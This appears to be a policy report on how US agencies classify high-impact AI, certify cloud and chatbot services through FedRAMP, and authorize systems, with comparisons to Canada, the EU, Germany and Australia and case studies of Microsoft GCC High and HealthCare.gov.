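Agencies had begun publishing these inventories in January, before the deadline. In April, FedScoop asked 28 agencies whether they had complied and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and had retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. NASA said its only high-impact use had the proper guardrails,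 but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, neither replied nor posted an update.

Some agencies reduced their obligations by reclassifying AI systems as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records-management system, and the Energy Department did it for two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory. These changes may well have been correct, since an office assistant that drafts emails does not normally make decisions about people.

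Waivers were rare. The one FedScoop described was for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which did not need a waiver because the Energy Department had classified it as not high-impact. Agencies more often determined that a use they had presumed to be high-impact was not. The inventory contains 110 such uses, or about one for every four that kept the high-impact label. This is unsurprising under the rules, because a waiver needs a risk assessment and a new certification every year and exempts a use only from the practices it names, whereas a finding that the use is not high-impact exempts it from all seven practices and does not expire.

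Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version. The department had mostly filled in the missing safeguard information for its more than 50 high-impact uses. But Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity tool for travelers without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard information it had published earlier. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a license plate tool back to "pilot", although it had been in operation since September 2025. The update also showed that a high-impact translation tool for immigration interviews, listed in January as not yet deployed, had been running since June 2025. The only upgrade was for an airport screening tool.

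### When a tool "only informs" a decision

Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had put in the equivalent high-risk categories in 2024, 175 were still listed as high-impact in 2025 and 32 were not. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department. Agencies explained more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI was not a principal basis for a decision.

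*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), by the director of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, gives the most detailed official account of this reasoning. It considers tools that screen résumés or summarize candidates. In OPM's view, the AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the evidence, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result, because the official's own judgment then justifies the decision.

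Under this test, the AI's summary must point to the documents it relies on, and the official must read the underlying record and be able to reach the same result from it. If officials in practice "ratify AI outputs" without doing so, Kupor wrote, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. That distinction is sensible, and it sets a stricter standard than requiring only a human's approval.

The classification now depends on how officials with heavy workloads will behave. An official with 400 applications, and summaries that are nearly always right, has good reason to stop opening the files. The tool would then become high-impact without anyone having changed it. OPM expects agencies to check the tool's accuracy by sampling its output, but accurate output doesn't show that the official is still reviewing the files. Monitoring and operator assessment are the duties most likely to reveal that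 the official has stopped, but they apply automatically only if the agency has already classified the use as high-impact.

Staffing makes this worse. In October, Will (2026) reported in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that an IT official at the Agriculture Department said cuts had made it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop. An agency in that position can hardly rely on careful human review to keep its tools out of the high-impact category.

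Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, argued in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026) that a tool that assesses candidates and makes recommendations may escape the safeguards, even though it will probably strongly influence who gets the job. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

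That question would cover many more tools, some of them trivial. OPM, by contrast, complained in *Hey Siri Hire a Federal Employee* that others were being "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard while hiring took an average of 87 days. Both sides have a point. A broad test with seven fixed duties would burden harmless tools, so a broader test probably needs lighter duties for the lowest-risk uses.

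A dispute at the Small Business Administration (SBA) shows that a use's classification can depend on who makes it. The agency was piloting a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans. Its inspector general believed the use was high-impact, and OMB's list does include fraud detection in government services. Managers replied that it did not qualify, even though the model might flag loans as fraudulent, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The pilot was missing from the SBA's inventory, and the agency had no process for identifying high-impact uses. The SBA published its first inventory only in March 2026, according to GAO (2026), the audit office of Congress, so outsiders had little chance of noticing the problem earlier.

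### Canada's questionnaire and Europe's list

Canada asks a question similar to Friedler's. Its rules cover automated systems that make or support decisions affecting a client's legal rights, privileges or interests, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. A system can therefore be covered even if an official makes every final decision.

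The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before an automated decision system goes into production. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. It covers effects on rights, health, economic interests and ecosystems, including how long the effects last and whether they can be reversed. The resulting score places the project at one of four impact levels.

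The duties increase with the level. Guidance from the Government of Canada (2025) requires peer review for projects at levels 2, 3 and 4, with at least one expert for levels 2 and 3. At levels 3 and 4, a person must make the final decision. The department must also update the assessment when the system's functions or scope change.

This design makes it harder to avoid the safeguards with a single argument about "principal basis", and it gives low-risk tools lighter safeguards than the full set. But the department still answers the questions about its own project, so a program manager who wants a lower score can describe the effects as brief and reversible. Publishing the answers helps because critics can dispute a particular answer instead of a general conclusion.

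The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, starts with a list of high-risk uses, including AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits and services. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, makes the initial classification based on the system's intended purpose. A listed system is exempt from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does preparatory work and does not materially influence the decision. This exception resembles the American one, but it never applies to a system that profiles individuals.

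Under the EU AI Act, a public body must generally carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses a high-risk system. The assessment describes how and how often the body will use the system, who might be affected, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. The body then reports the results to the national regulator. The Act as adopted set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act to December 2, 2027 at the latest. Public bodies should therefore check the current text before planning around either date.

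### A benefits chatbot under the American and Canadian rules

Suppose a benefits agency puts a chatbot on its website. The chatbot asks a visitor about her income and household, then tells her whether she is likely to qualify. If she decides to apply, it fills in the form and sends a summary to a caseworker, who makes the decision.

In the United States, the summary falls within a category presumed to be high-impact because it is part of deciding on a benefit claim. If caseworkers read the whole application and reach their own conclusions, the agency can document that the summary is not a principal basis for the decision and skip the seven practices. If caseworkers mostly copy the summary's conclusion into the file, the use is high-impact. The agency has to predict which will happen before any caseworker has used the chatbot.

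A chatbot's answer about eligibility for benefits is harder to classify. Suppose the chatbot wrongly counts a child's disability payment as income and tells a mother that she earns too much to qualify. She believes it and doesn't apply. The agency has made no decision, so she gets no denial letter and has nothing to appeal.

There is a good case that this use is high-impact, because OMB's list includes the ability to apply for benefits and the chatbot's answer significantly affected her access to them. An official who wanted to avoid the extra work could reply that the chatbot only gives information and that the agency made no decision. That argument could succeed. In a passage on risk, OMB recognizes that AI can cause harm when it "merely informs" a decision or when it is not apparent that a decision took place, but the passage does not make such a use high-impact.

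In Canada, the department must complete the questionnaire because the summary supports an administrative decision, even if caseworkers read carefully. The level would depend on the answers. The department can usually reverse a wrongly refused benefit, but it may not be able to reverse an eviction that happens in the meantime. At level 2, at least one outside expert would have to review the project. At level 3, a caseworker would have to make the final decision, as already planned.

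The mother who never applied could still fall outside the Canadian rules. If the eligibility questions and the application form are parts of one system, the assessment ought to cover both. But if the department offers the eligibility checker as a separate information page, it can argue that the checker supports no administrative decision. In either country, the agency would probably find her case only if it kept the conversations that ended without an application and had someone check a sample.

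## Cloud security certification

The servers, logins and backups behind a chatbot are usually the same whether it is high-impact at a benefits agency or a harmless drafting aid elsewhere. Before 2011, each agency that wanted a cloud service checked all of this for itself. Agencies sometimes interpreted the same federal requirements differently, according to a March 2026 investigation by ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom. The Obama administration created FedRAMP, the subject of that investigation, so that one review could serve every agency, an approach known as "do once, use many times".

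A cloud service provider assembles a package of security evidence. An independent assessor normally checks it, FedRAMP reviews the result, and the service appears as certified on a public website called the FedRAMP Marketplace. Agencies can then read the same package instead of each starting a new assessment, but each agency still decides whether to authorize a system that uses the service. FedRAMP (2025) counted 350 new agency approvals that reused existing packages in the fiscal year ending September 2025.

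Congress wrote FedRAMP into law at the end of 2022, and OMB ordered a complete overhaul in 2024. As a result, FedRAMP stopped calling its certificate an "authorization" in May 2026 and now calls it a "certification". Agencies use "authorization" for their own decision to run a system. FedRAMP's authorization never meant that someone had accepted the risk on behalf of the entire federal government, but according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, far too many people inside and outside government thought it did.

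Agencies generally have to treat a certified service's package as adequate. Under FedRAMP (2026), an agency may ask the provider to clarify something, but it may not require additional material unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. This spares providers from answering a separate questionnaire for each agency, which is a large part of the saving. However, it could be awkward for AI systems. If the package doesn't cover how well a chatbot resists prompt injection, an agency may need such a finding before it can require test results from the vendor, though it can still run its own tests.

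### Written plans and measured outcomes

FedRAMP offers two types of certification. The older, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of NIST's control catalog. The provider documents how it meets each control, and an assessor checks the service against that description. FedRAMP describes Rev5 as a point-in-time assessment based mainly on paperwork. The newer, 20x, replaces the list of controls with Key Security Indicators, security outcomes that the provider must demonstrate, preferably with software that checks them continuously.

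If a provider has to limit the network traffic that reaches its servers, a traditional Rev5 plan would describe the firewall in a paragraph. A 20x provider might instead have one program that reads the firewall's settings every hour and another that counts the connections it blocked. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) also uses a firewall to explain the evidence FedRAMP wants. The provider first shows that the blocking rules are in place, and then that the firewall is actually blocking traffic. A written plan can describe the rules accurately without proving that the firewall blocks traffic.

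The types also differ in how much an assessor checks each year. Under Rev5, the assessor has to check a core set of controls every year but can spread the rest over three years. For 20x services in the three higher classes, the assessor checks every indicator every year.

On June 24, 2026, FedRAMP released its Consolidated Rules for 2026, which cover both Rev5 and 20x certifications and took effect on July 4. The rules move Rev5 closer to 20x. Both now use a "security decision record" instead of a system security plan, because FedRAMP wants to know what a provider has done and considers its plans "not particularly relevant". Providers must also continue to prove their security after certification. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what they must report every quarter, including incidents and major changes.

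FedRAMP is phasing out Rev5 and will take no new applications for it after June 11, 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026). Existing Rev5 certificates will stay active until at least the end of 2028 if their holders adopt the new rules. An agency that buys a chatbot in the next two years could therefore receive either a Rev5 package or the kind that replaces it.

### Classes A to D

FedRAMP used to rate services low, moderate or high, the same words agencies use for the impact level of their own systems. It now uses four classes, from Class A (minimal assurance) to Class D (significant assurance). The table lists the requirements in FedRAMP (2026) alongside the old levels that most closely match them.

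| Class | Closest old level | Outside check | Automated checks for each indicator under 20x |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None; a new entry level | Recent audit under another scheme | Optional |
| B | Low | FedRAMP-recognized assessor, every year | At least 1 recommended |
| C | Moderate | FedRAMP-recognized assessor, every year | At least 2 required |
| D | High | FedRAMP-recognized assessor, every year | At least 4 required |

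For Class A, the provider must have completed an accepted assessment in the past 12 months, such as a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an accounting firm examines how a company's security controls worked over a period of time. The provider must also address seven of the Key Security Indicators, including encryption, account management and staff training. Hiring a FedRAMP-recognized assessor is optional. Class A therefore suits a trial with unimportant data better than a chatbot into which staff will paste contract records.

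FedRAMP began accepting 20x applications for Class A on August 3, 2026, and for Classes B and C on August 31. In October, it was still asking for comments on the requirements for a Class D pilot.

Class D requires at least four automated checks where Class C requires two, so an official can be more confident with Class D that, say, accounts of former employees are closed. The additional checks provide no evidence about what the chatbot tells people, and a Class D chatbot could give worse answers about leave than a Class A one. An official could easily miss this and read the classes as grades for the whole product.

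### The priority track for AI chat services

In August 2025, FedRAMP began to move certain AI services to the front of the queue. Its Board and the council of agencies' chief information officers had recommended this for conversational AI that federal workers would use routinely. FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria for the provider:

- The service has features for large organizations, such as single sign-on, access based on a person's role, and real-time analytics.
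- The provider guarantees that it separates and protects customer data, and that nothing a model learns from that data leaves the customer's environment without permission.
- At least five large agencies want the service, or the chief information officers' council has specifically recommended it.
- Agencies can buy it through the General Services Administration's main purchasing schedule.
- The provider can meet the requirements for 20x within two months of joining the track.

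The second criterion matters a great deal for AI because a model trained on one agency's records might reveal them to another customer. But a service could meet all five criteria even if no one had measured how often its answers are right.

OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise was the first AI service on the FedRAMP prioritization list. Nazzaro (2025), in *Perplexity becomes second AI platform cleared for FedRAMP prioritization*, reported that Perplexity, an AI search service, was added in November. The General Services Administration had also agreed with Perplexity on a price of 25 cents per agency. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compared the government's AI deals with a "free" security upgrade that Microsoft offered agencies after cyberattacks in the early 2020s, and warned that such offers are never really free. Agencies will certainly not hesitate over a price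 of 25 cents, so the security review has to be what makes them consider the purchase carefully.

FedRAMP piloted 20x before the Consolidated Rules came out. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* reports that the first pilot received 26 complete packages, twice as many as staff managed to review during that phase. Certificates from the pilots remain valid, and since October 2026 the Marketplace has marked them so agencies can tell them from full certificates.

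Will (2026), in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification*, counted the 20x certificates in early November. Seven services held a Class A certificate. Twelve services, including Google's Gemini for Government, held a pilot certificate at Class B, and more than a dozen, including ChatGPT, held one at Class C. Perplexity had just become the first company with a full Class C certificate under the new rules. Nearly 100 other products, some of them from Anthropic, had started the process. Nobody yet had a full certificate at Class B or any 20x certificate at Class D.

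Perplexity's certificate allowed the General Services Administration and the Department of Agriculture to use its enterprise product, which searches the live web and cites its sources. In its announcement, the company presented the certificate as a step in its commitment to "accurate" AI. The product may well be accurate, but the certificate is not evidence of that. Because the product reads web pages written by strangers, customers also have reason to ask about prompt injection, which the certification requirements do not address.

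Outsiders cannot easily judge how well reuse is working for these products. FedRAMP says that agencies across government already use services that hold pilot certificates, but acknowledges that it lacks the data to show this. It stopped displaying reuse figures on the Marketplace in July 2026 (FedRAMP, 2026).

### What the Key Security Indicators cover

FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists 46 indicators in ten groups.

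| Subject | Indicators | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Network and system design | 8 | Limits on traffic into and out of the service |
| Service configuration | 8 | Encryption of stored and transmitted information |
| Accounts and access | 6 | Each user can reach only what they need |
| Logging and monitoring | 5 | Central logs that an intruder cannot easily alter |
| Policy and inventory | 5 | An automatic inventory of everything in the service |
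| Change management | 4 | A log of every modification |
| Recovery | 4 | Tests of whether the service can recover from a failure |
| Incident response | 3 | Reviews of past incidents for patterns |
| Suppliers | 2 | Monitoring of other companies' software for weaknesses |
| Staff training | 1 | Reviews of whether security training works |

A chatbot has to meet the same 46 indicators as a payroll service, and none of them concerns whether a model's answers are correct or whether it keeps refusing a harmful request when a user rewords it. The word "model" appears only in phrases about how a provider grants access to accounts and logs.

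The indicator that most plausibly covers the model is in the change management group, where FedRAMP expects automated testing of changes throughout deployment. Replacing the model behind a chatbot is a change, and a careful provider would test the new model's answers. But FedRAMP does not specify what the tests must examine, so a provider that confirmed only that the new model loads, responds within two seconds and writes to the log could reasonably claim to have met the indicator.

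Another indicator calls for cryptographic checks on the integrity of software and other resources. These checks can show that the model file is identical to the one the developer released, which protects against someone replacing it. They don't test whether the model's answers are correct, so the file will still pass if the original model produces the false statement that employees can carry over 35 days of leave.

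FedRAMP links three of its indicators to NIST control SI-10, information input validation. For conventional software, this means checking that an input has the expected form, such as a date in a date field. It is one of the standard protections against SQL injection. A chatbot's input is ordinary language, so an email with a hidden instruction has the same form as any other email and passes the check.

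The access indicators are more useful. If a chatbot's account can open only the leave handbook, an attacker who takes control of the model cannot make it read personnel files. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommended this kind of limit for language models, and FedRAMP requires providers to keep reviewing such limits. However, the indicators apply to the provider's service, so an agency that connects the chatbot to its own mailboxes and files has to set the limits on those itself.

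FedRAMP has a good reason not to certify correctness in general. The right answer to a question about leave depends on the agency's rules, and one certificate cannot cover the rules of hundreds of agencies. That reason does not apply to prompt injection or refusals. Resistance to a standard set of attacks depends largely on the model and the provider's filters, which many customers share, so testing it once and sharing the result would suit FedRAMP's principle of "do once, use many times". The result would go out of date whenever the provider changed the model, but 20x already expects providers to repeat other checks continuously.

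FedRAMP's rule about generative AI concerns the evidence in the package. Providers collect "deterministic telemetry", FedRAMP's term for verifiable data taken directly from a system about its state, settings or behavior. The definition excludes the output of generative AI because such output is not a factual record of the system's state. For instance, a provider may not submit a language model's answer as proof that the firewall is on, and has to read the setting directly from the system instead.

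This rule is sensible because a factual record has to be reproducible and a model's answers often are not. FedRAMP recognizes this problem when a model describes a firewall, but its indicators do not address it when a model describes leave rules to an employee.

### Who checks the provider's evidence

The original 2011 memorandum on FedRAMP called for independent assessors, and nearly all providers above Class A still have to use one. FedRAMP can assess a service directly only if it has given the service priority, and it describes this as "extremely rare".

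FedRAMP (2026) sets rules for the firms that assess cloud services. An assessor needs accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation, which reviews assessors every year and fully reassesses them every two years. An assessor that has advised a provider on a service must wait two years before assessing that service, and must not let the provider's demands influence its findings. FedRAMP can withdraw recognition, and an assessor that loses it twice can never get it back. During an assessment, the assessor must examine the safeguards themselves, including code where appropriate, instead of relying on documents or screenshots.

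These accreditation requirements should make assessors more competent and keep them from assessing work they advised on. But the provider still chooses and pays the assessor, and can hire another firm the next year. The accreditation covers cybersecurity inspection, so an agency should not assume that an assessor has ever tried to attack a language model.

ProPublica found that FedRAMP knew about the conflict of interest. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to tell its reviewers in confidence about problems they did not want to raise with their clients or put in an official report. People who had worked with the program told ProPublica that this brought out security problems the government might otherwise have missed, but also undermined the purpose of independent assessors. If an assessor shares some doubts only in confidence, an agency that reads only the official report will miss them.

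The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, told ProPublica that having providers pay their assessors creates no inherent conflict for professional auditors who meet their ethical and contractual duties. It added that the correct process is to record problems formally so that the provider can fix them. Companies also pay the accountants who audit their finances, and this doesn't make every audit worthless. But investors who rely on a bad audit can sometimes sue, while people whose records leak from a certified service are in a much weaker position. FedRAMP could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning assessors to providers, or by doing more assessments itself if it had the staff.

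### How Microsoft's government cloud was certified

The best-documented test of these safeguards is the review of Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High), a set of email, meeting and office services for sensitive government data. GCC High is not an AI product, but it went through the same program that now certifies chatbots. The account below comes from ProPublica, which drew on internal records and interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

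The Justice Department approved Microsoft's GCC High for its own use in early 2020, after an assessor hired by Microsoft had evaluated it. It reached FedRAMP for review that April. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing where data traveled between servers and where Microsoft encrypted it. They offered to start with the email service alone, but Microsoft never supplied the detail they wanted. According to a former reviewer, two successive assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, privately told FedRAMP that they could not get enough information from Microsoft to assess the product properly either. Kratos denied that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet, and Coalfire did not answer ProPublica's questions.

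By October 2023, FedRAMP staff had spent 480 hours reviewing Microsoft's GCC High and held 18 detailed technical sessions. The interim director then ended the review and told Microsoft to start over. Microsoft objected, and the Justice Department, which already depended on GCC High, took its side. A new FedRAMP director restarted the review in 2024. The new team finished reviewing only two of the product's many services and wrote of a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

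FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway, on December 26, 2024. Agencies were already using it, and the team noted in its summary that a refusal would affect those agencies. FedRAMP attached conditions and a report warning agencies of unknown risks.

Microsoft disputes much of this. It told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation and fixed problems where possible. Its representative in the talks said there was no standard for the diagrams, so the company could never know what would satisfy the reviewers. His objection about the standard was reasonable, although reviewers said that Amazon and Google routinely provided the same kind of detail. ProPublica showed that FedRAMP certified GCC High after its own reviewers had said they could not judge the product's security, but it did not show that the missing diagrams led to a breach.

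For AI, the most important part of this case is that agencies could use GCC High while it was still under review. By the end, so many relied on it that refusing a certificate had become very difficult. The same could happen with chatbots, because agencies have adopted services with pilot certificates before those services completed the full process. The pilot services did pass a review first, but if a later assessment went badly, FedRAMP would have to decide whether to take a popular tool away from thousands of employees.

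### Fewer staff and faster reviews

FedRAMP now has much less capacity for long disputes with a provider. The Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, cut FedRAMP's staff and budget early on. ProPublica reported that roughly two dozen employees remained and that the annual budget was $10 million, the lowest in a decade. In September 2025, with nearly ten full-time positions open, FedRAMP named hiring and keeping qualified staff as its biggest risk.

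FedRAMP still sped up its approvals. It approved just over 350 services in its first 13 years, or about 27 a year, but 131 in fiscal year 2025 under Rev5 alone. It also cut its final review from more than a year to under 30 days. Former staff told ProPublica that the program had become little more than a rubber stamp. FedRAMP attributes the faster pace to better priorities, saying that nearly the whole team had worked on clearing the backlog.

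FedRAMP's own account suggests that the reviews also became narrower. Its Board decided that the final review should make sure agencies had the information they needed, instead of trying to eliminate all risk. The General Services Administration went further, telling ProPublica that agencies are responsible for judging whether a service is secure enough and that FedRAMP only makes sure they have the information to do so. This division of labor would be reasonable if agencies studied the packages closely, but ProPublica found that they often lack the staff. In those cases, the decision may depend mostly on the provider's claims and on an assessor the provider pays.

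FedRAMP still has a strong case against the old system. At the start of the 2025 fiscal year, nearly 90 services were waiting for approval, and the program had planned to complete only 50. A new provider that found an agency sponsor could expect the process to take two to three years. Providers also built separate government versions of their products, which FedRAMP described as less effective and more expensive than the commercial ones. A delay of that length would make little sense for AI, because the developer would probably have replaced a chatbot's model several times before the chatbot was certified.

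Besides saving time, an automated check can find a change to a system the day it happens, whereas a written plan starts to go out of date as soon as the system changes. Automation might also have shortened the argument over GCC High, because reviewers could have asked for measurements showing which connections were encrypted instead of disputing how to draw a diagram. Under the new rules, a provider must confirm the contents of its package in the seven days before it applies, so agencies should at least start with current information.

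The weakness of automated checks is that the provider writes them. A check can run every hour and pass every time while covering only half of the servers. Assessors have to look for such gaps, which is why FedRAMP advises them to combine measurements with interviews and their own research. Automation makes the assessor's judgment more important in one respect, because a single mistake in a check can produce thousands of false passes.

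Some security outcomes are also hard to measure. Software can check whether a connection is encrypted, but there is no simple yes-or-no test for whether a chatbot resists manipulation. An indicator for that would need a set of attacks, a pass mark and someone to keep the attacks current. FedRAMP has not taken on this work and would struggle to do it with its present staff.

### Germany's and Australia's schemes

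Germany has come closest to certifying the model as well as the cloud. Its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes C5, a catalog of security criteria for cloud services. The provider hires an auditor, who reports either on whether the safeguards are suitably designed at one point in time or on whether they also worked over a period. The customer reads the report and draws its own conclusions. The 2020 edition of C5 covers 17 areas, most of which resemble FedRAMP's, such as access, encryption, suppliers and recovery. Like FedRAMP's indicators, C5 does not cover the accuracy of a model's answers.

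In 2021 the BSI added AIC4, a catalog for AI cloud services that builds on C5. Its criteria cover security and robustness, performance, reliability, data quality, data management, explainability and bias. A provider has to set performance requirements for its model, test the model against them, and test how it holds up against attacks such as manipulated inputs. FedRAMP's list does not cover these subjects.

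However, an AIC4 auditor mainly examines whether the provider did this work properly, and does not test the model with the agency's own questions. The provider also sets the performance requirements. For the leave chatbot, a good AIC4 report could show that the provider had set an accuracy target and met it. That would be useful to know, but it would be weak evidence that the chatbot answers questions about one agency's leave rules correctly. AIC4 is also older than the current generation of chatbots. The BSI published it before researchers had named prompt injection, so an agency should check how the auditor applied the general criteria on attacks to prompt injection.

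Australia relies more on the customer's decision. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cybersecurity and intelligence agency, endorses individual assessors through its Infosec Registered Assessors Program (IRAP). An IRAP assessor compares a service with the government's Information Security Manual and reports its strengths and weaknesses, but does not certify it or approve it for use. The directorate itself certified cloud services until 2020. Providers commonly commission and pay for IRAP assessments, so Australia has the same conflict of interest as the United States.

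In 2024 the directorate added a control to the manual telling developers of language model applications to address ten well-known risks, the first of which is prompt injection. An IRAP assessor can therefore ask what a developer has done about prompt injection, while a FedRAMP assessor working through the 46 indicators has no specific reason to ask. The developer might answer that it has installed a filter, but somebody would still have to attack the chatbot to find out how often attacks get past it.

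## The decision to authorize a system

A cloud certificate reaches the authorizing official as one part of a larger package about the agency's own system.

### What the official reads and signs

The package starts with a description of the system. According to GAO's *Healthcare.Gov* (2014), NIST's guidelines call for a security plan that lists the system's components, which together form its authorization boundary, and the other systems it connects to. The plan also names the people responsible, explains how each control works, and gives a reason for omitting any control that NIST recommends. If the staff chatbot searches a shared drive and reads email, the system owner has to decide whether the drive and the mail server fall inside the boundary, because the assessor will probably not examine anything outside it.

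The assessment report covers what the assessors tested and the weaknesses they found. The plan of action lists each weakness as a task with an owner and a due date. The chatbot's plan might have three entries. Former employees' accounts stay open for five days, and the help desk will fix this by March. Security staff do not yet receive the chatbot's logs, and the vendor will connect them by April. In 4 of 50 attempts, the assessors got the chatbot to obey an instruction hidden in a document. Nobody can give a realistic completion date for this last task, because prompt injection has no complete fix.

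By signing, the official accepts these remaining risks but does not certify that the system is secure. At the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), authorizations typically last one to three years, according to a 2016 case study of HealthCare.gov by the department's inspector general (HHS OIG). Under CMS's guide, officials should refuse authorization if a high-risk finding is still open, if the package lacks a security plan, risk assessment or security assessment, or if someone has already exploited a known weakness. Officials can also authorize a system for a short period and attach conditions.

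### Relying on a cloud certificate

When an agency builds on a certified cloud service, its system "inherits" controls from the provider. The agency still has to describe those controls in its own plan and judge whether they are good enough for its purpose.

The provider's certificate does not cover what the agency does with the service. Agency staff decide who gets an account, which features to switch on, what records to connect and who reads the logs. For example, an administrator might let a chatbot search every shared drive, including a folder open to all employees where someone saved a spreadsheet of disciplinary cases years ago. Employees may never have found the spreadsheet because they didn't know where to look, but the chatbot would find it as soon as one of them asked about a colleague. The agency would then have exposed the records even though every control in the provider's package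 worked.

### HealthCare.gov

On October 1, 2013, CMS opened HealthCare.gov, a website where people in states without their own marketplace could buy health insurance. To check who qualified for subsidies, its systems exchanged Social Security numbers, incomes and other personal details with agencies such as the Internal Revenue Service. Each main part of HealthCare.gov needed its own authorization. CMS's chief information officer signed full three-year authorizations for the identity system in March and for the data hub, which connected the site to other agencies, on September 6. The marketplace system, which handled the applications, was much further behind.

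Developers were still writing the marketplace system that summer, so CMS allowed very little independent security testing. "You can't test what is not built," one contractor told HHS OIG. In August and September, a contractor tested part of the eligibility and enrollment module, the only marketplace module due to open on October 1. Malfunctions in the module interfered with the test, which did not include operating systems or network hardware.

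On September 3, CMS authorized two other parts of the marketplace system, for health plans and dental coverage, with two high-risk findings still open. CMS's guide called for denying authorization, but the chief information officer judged the risk acceptable because staff had a plan to fix the problems. CMS later took those parts offline when it became clear that staff could not fix the problems before October 1.

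On September 24, a week before launch, CMS's chief information security officer warned that the marketplace system did not reasonably meet the agency's security requirements, citing the lack of testing. Because of this warning and the project's high profile, the CMS administrator, chief information officer and chief operating officer decided that someone more senior than the chief information officer should sign the authorization. The administrator, Marilyn Tavenner, signed it on September 27. According to the decision memorandum, the security contractor had not been able to test all the controls in one complete version of the system. Tavenner's authorization lasted six months and required continuous monitoring and a full security assessment within 60 to 90 days of October 1.

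CMS also made exceptions for states that wanted to connect to the data hub. It gave Mississippi, Oklahoma, Utah and West Virginia 60-day authorizations even though they had not resolved problems that CMS found in their paperwork. An official told GAO that such problems included open high-risk findings and the lack of an independent assessment. CMS turned no state away, because officials considered it critical that every state be able to connect.

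Outages began within two hours of the launch, and only six people managed to apply and choose a plan on the first day. Software defects and too little capacity caused these problems, not an attack. But the shortage of time that left security untested had also prevented CMS from testing whether the whole site worked.

CMS had the enrollment module assessed in December, within Tavenner's deadline, and the chief information officer signed a full one-year authorization on March 12, 2014. However, the December assessment again left out operating systems and network hardware, and GAO found that testing was still incomplete in June. GAO also found that CMS did not always enforce strong passwords, had missed software patches, and let supporting systems reach the public internet. A contractor had set up an administrative network insecurely.

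CMS and its contractors disagreed about who was responsible for some of these controls. CMS had named one subcontractor as the manager of the firewall rules, but the subcontractor's statement of work did not include that task, and its staff thought another company was doing it.

HHS accepted all 22 of GAO's technical recommendations and three of its six broader ones, and partly accepted the other three. It denied that CMS had accepted significant risks in September 2013. It argued that independent testers had examined the parts that opened on October 1 and had left no high-risk findings open. GAO replied that CMS had never tested all the controls together, so it could have missed serious weaknesses. GAO's argument is stronger, because good results for the tested parts do not show that the untested parts were secure. However, GAO's audit does not show that attackers stole applicants' data,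 and CMS said that its exceptions for the four states had not led to any data being compromised. GAO again called for stronger security and privacy controls in a follow-up audit, *Healthcare.gov* (2016).

HHS and GAO also disagreed about inherited controls. HealthCare.gov's marketplace system ran on servers and infrastructure that other contractors managed as cloud services. Of the 312 controls and enhancements in its security plan, 125 came from other systems, and the plan gave only their sources. HHS pointed out that CMS had assessed and authorized the two cloud layers separately in November 2012 and January 2013, which is essentially the argument for reusing a FedRAMP certificate. GAO answered that controls that work in one layer may be inadequate once that layer is connected to others. An agency can accept both points by relying on the provider's tests for the provider's servers and doing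 its own tests where the layers meet, since that is where problems like the missing firewall manager arise.

### How a launch date turns missing evidence into accepted risk

An official who lacks a test result can normally wait for it, but CMS's leaders never formally discussed delaying the launch of HealthCare.gov. HHS OIG found that some staff wrongly believed the law set the October 1 date, when it required coverage to begin by January 1, 2014. Others feared that a delay would strengthen efforts in Congress to repeal the health care law. The main contractor never asked for more time because the White House had publicly committed to the date.

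Once delay was out of the question, Tavenner could only add an unfinished test to the risks she was accepting. But an untested control is harder to judge than a known weakness. If testers find that passwords are too short, an official can estimate what an attacker might do and decide whether to accept that risk for a month. If nobody has tested the passwords, they may be fine or very easy to guess. The official is then accepting a risk of unknown size, although the memorandum lists it in a single line, just as it would a known weakness.

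Moving the decision to a more senior person did not solve this. NIST's guidance favors a signer who is responsible for the mission, as Tavenner was, but that responsibility also meant she would bear much of the blame for a missed launch. Her conditions led to a test, but it came more than two months after applicants had started entering their details. Her six-month authorization covered almost the entire first enrollment period, and by the end of that period 5.4 million people had selected a plan through the federal marketplace.

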